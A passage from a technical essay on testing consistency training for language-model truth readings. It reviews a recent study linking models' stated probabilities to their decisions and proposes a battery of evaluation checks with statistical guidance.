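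The newest evidence is more favourable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about every case, some about probabilities and some about what to do. The cases came from kidney disease screening, games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf) and the results of social science experiments. They then tried to explain a model's answers about each case with a single number, its inferred belief. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from the probability questions predicted the decisions well, and a belief inferred from the decisions predicted the probability answers well, with 80 to 95 per cent of cases ranked correctly. Predictions stayed accurate for types of instruction and subjects left out when fitting the statistical model. Weaker models did much worse.

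This suggests that the mismatch Pal and colleagues found is shrinking as models improve. But the inferred belief comes entirely from the model's own answers, so a model with firm but false beliefs would also score well. The medical and Werewolf results both rest on probabilities that the models stated, and probabilities read from the logits may behave differently.

### An acceptance test

A test of consistency training should compare three models on the same statements. The first is the untrained model, with its readings averaged over negation pairs and then corrected with a fitted temperature, neither of which requires training the model. The second is trained on labels without the consistency penalty. The third is trained on the same labels with the penalty, and its readings are also corrected with a fitted temperature. If the third model's advantage disappears after this correction, the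 penalty only changed the scale of the readings.

| Check | What to measure | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out truth | Accuracy, Brier score and AUROC on new labelled statements | The readings agree on something other than the truth |
| Spread | The distribution of readings, for real and invented subjects | The model has collapsed, or is certain without grounds |
| Unseen wordings | Violations and accuracy with new negations, formats and languages | The model has learned the training templates |
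| Distractions | Changes in readings after a stray opinion or irrelevant text | The readings follow the prompt instead of the facts |
| Free-text answers | The share of true claims in ordinary written replies | Training changed "Yes" and "No" but not what the model writes |
| Decisions | Choices made in separate conversations, with stated costs | Something other than the readings determines what the model does |
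| Reserved checks | A rule and a labelled set that played no part in training or tuning | The developers fitted the model to their own tests |

The labelled statements should come from the same source as those the model will be used on, plus some common misconceptions and some forecasting questions that were settled only after training. The misconceptions show whether the readings follow truth or popular belief. The forecasting questions are the nearest substitute for statements that nobody could have labelled. It also helps to report separately on subjects where the model did badly before consistency training, because consistency is most likely to have entrenched errors there. These subjects should be chosen using a different sample, since otherwise some of the worst results will improve by chance alone.

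Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes many statements. If two models give different answers to 100 statements out of 1,000, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so an advantage of less than 2 points could easily be due to chance.

For the distraction check, you can add a sentence such as "Alice thinks this is true" to a random half of the prompts and "Alice thinks this is false" to the rest. You can then compute the AUROC twice, once against the truth and once against Alice's opinion. The second AUROC should be close to 0.5.

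To test the readings against the model's decisions, we can tell the model that missing a true case is twice as bad as a false alarm. If p is the probability read from its logits, it should then act when 2p > 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/3. Changing how bad each error is moves this threshold, and the model's choices should move with it. If the choices move but switch at the wrong readings, the scale needs correcting. If they don't depend on the readings at all, the readings can't be used to predict what the model will do.

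The free-text check matters because little of the published work covers it. Dragonevskiy did not test it and trained only on text from templates. People who don't know which model wrote each reply should judge the claims.

The reserved rule should be one that the penalty doesn't cover. In Dragonevskiy's first training experiment, which had no anchor, training on labelled facts alone raised the betting profit from conjunctions from the untrained model's 0.070 to 0.118. Training with the penalty left it almost unchanged at 0.069. The penalty kept the model from becoming less consistent on conjunctions but didn't make it more consistent than the untrained model. Consistency on transitivity did improve once Dragonevskiy added an anchor.

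A reserved set can be used only once. If you use it to pick the best of 20 equally good checkpoints, and the chance errors in their scores are independent, the winner's score will on average be nearly two standard errors too high.

How much a failure matters depends on how the model is used. A team that only ranks claims for people to check can accept a model that fails on decisions but not one that fails on misconceptions, because people would check the false claims with the highest readings last.
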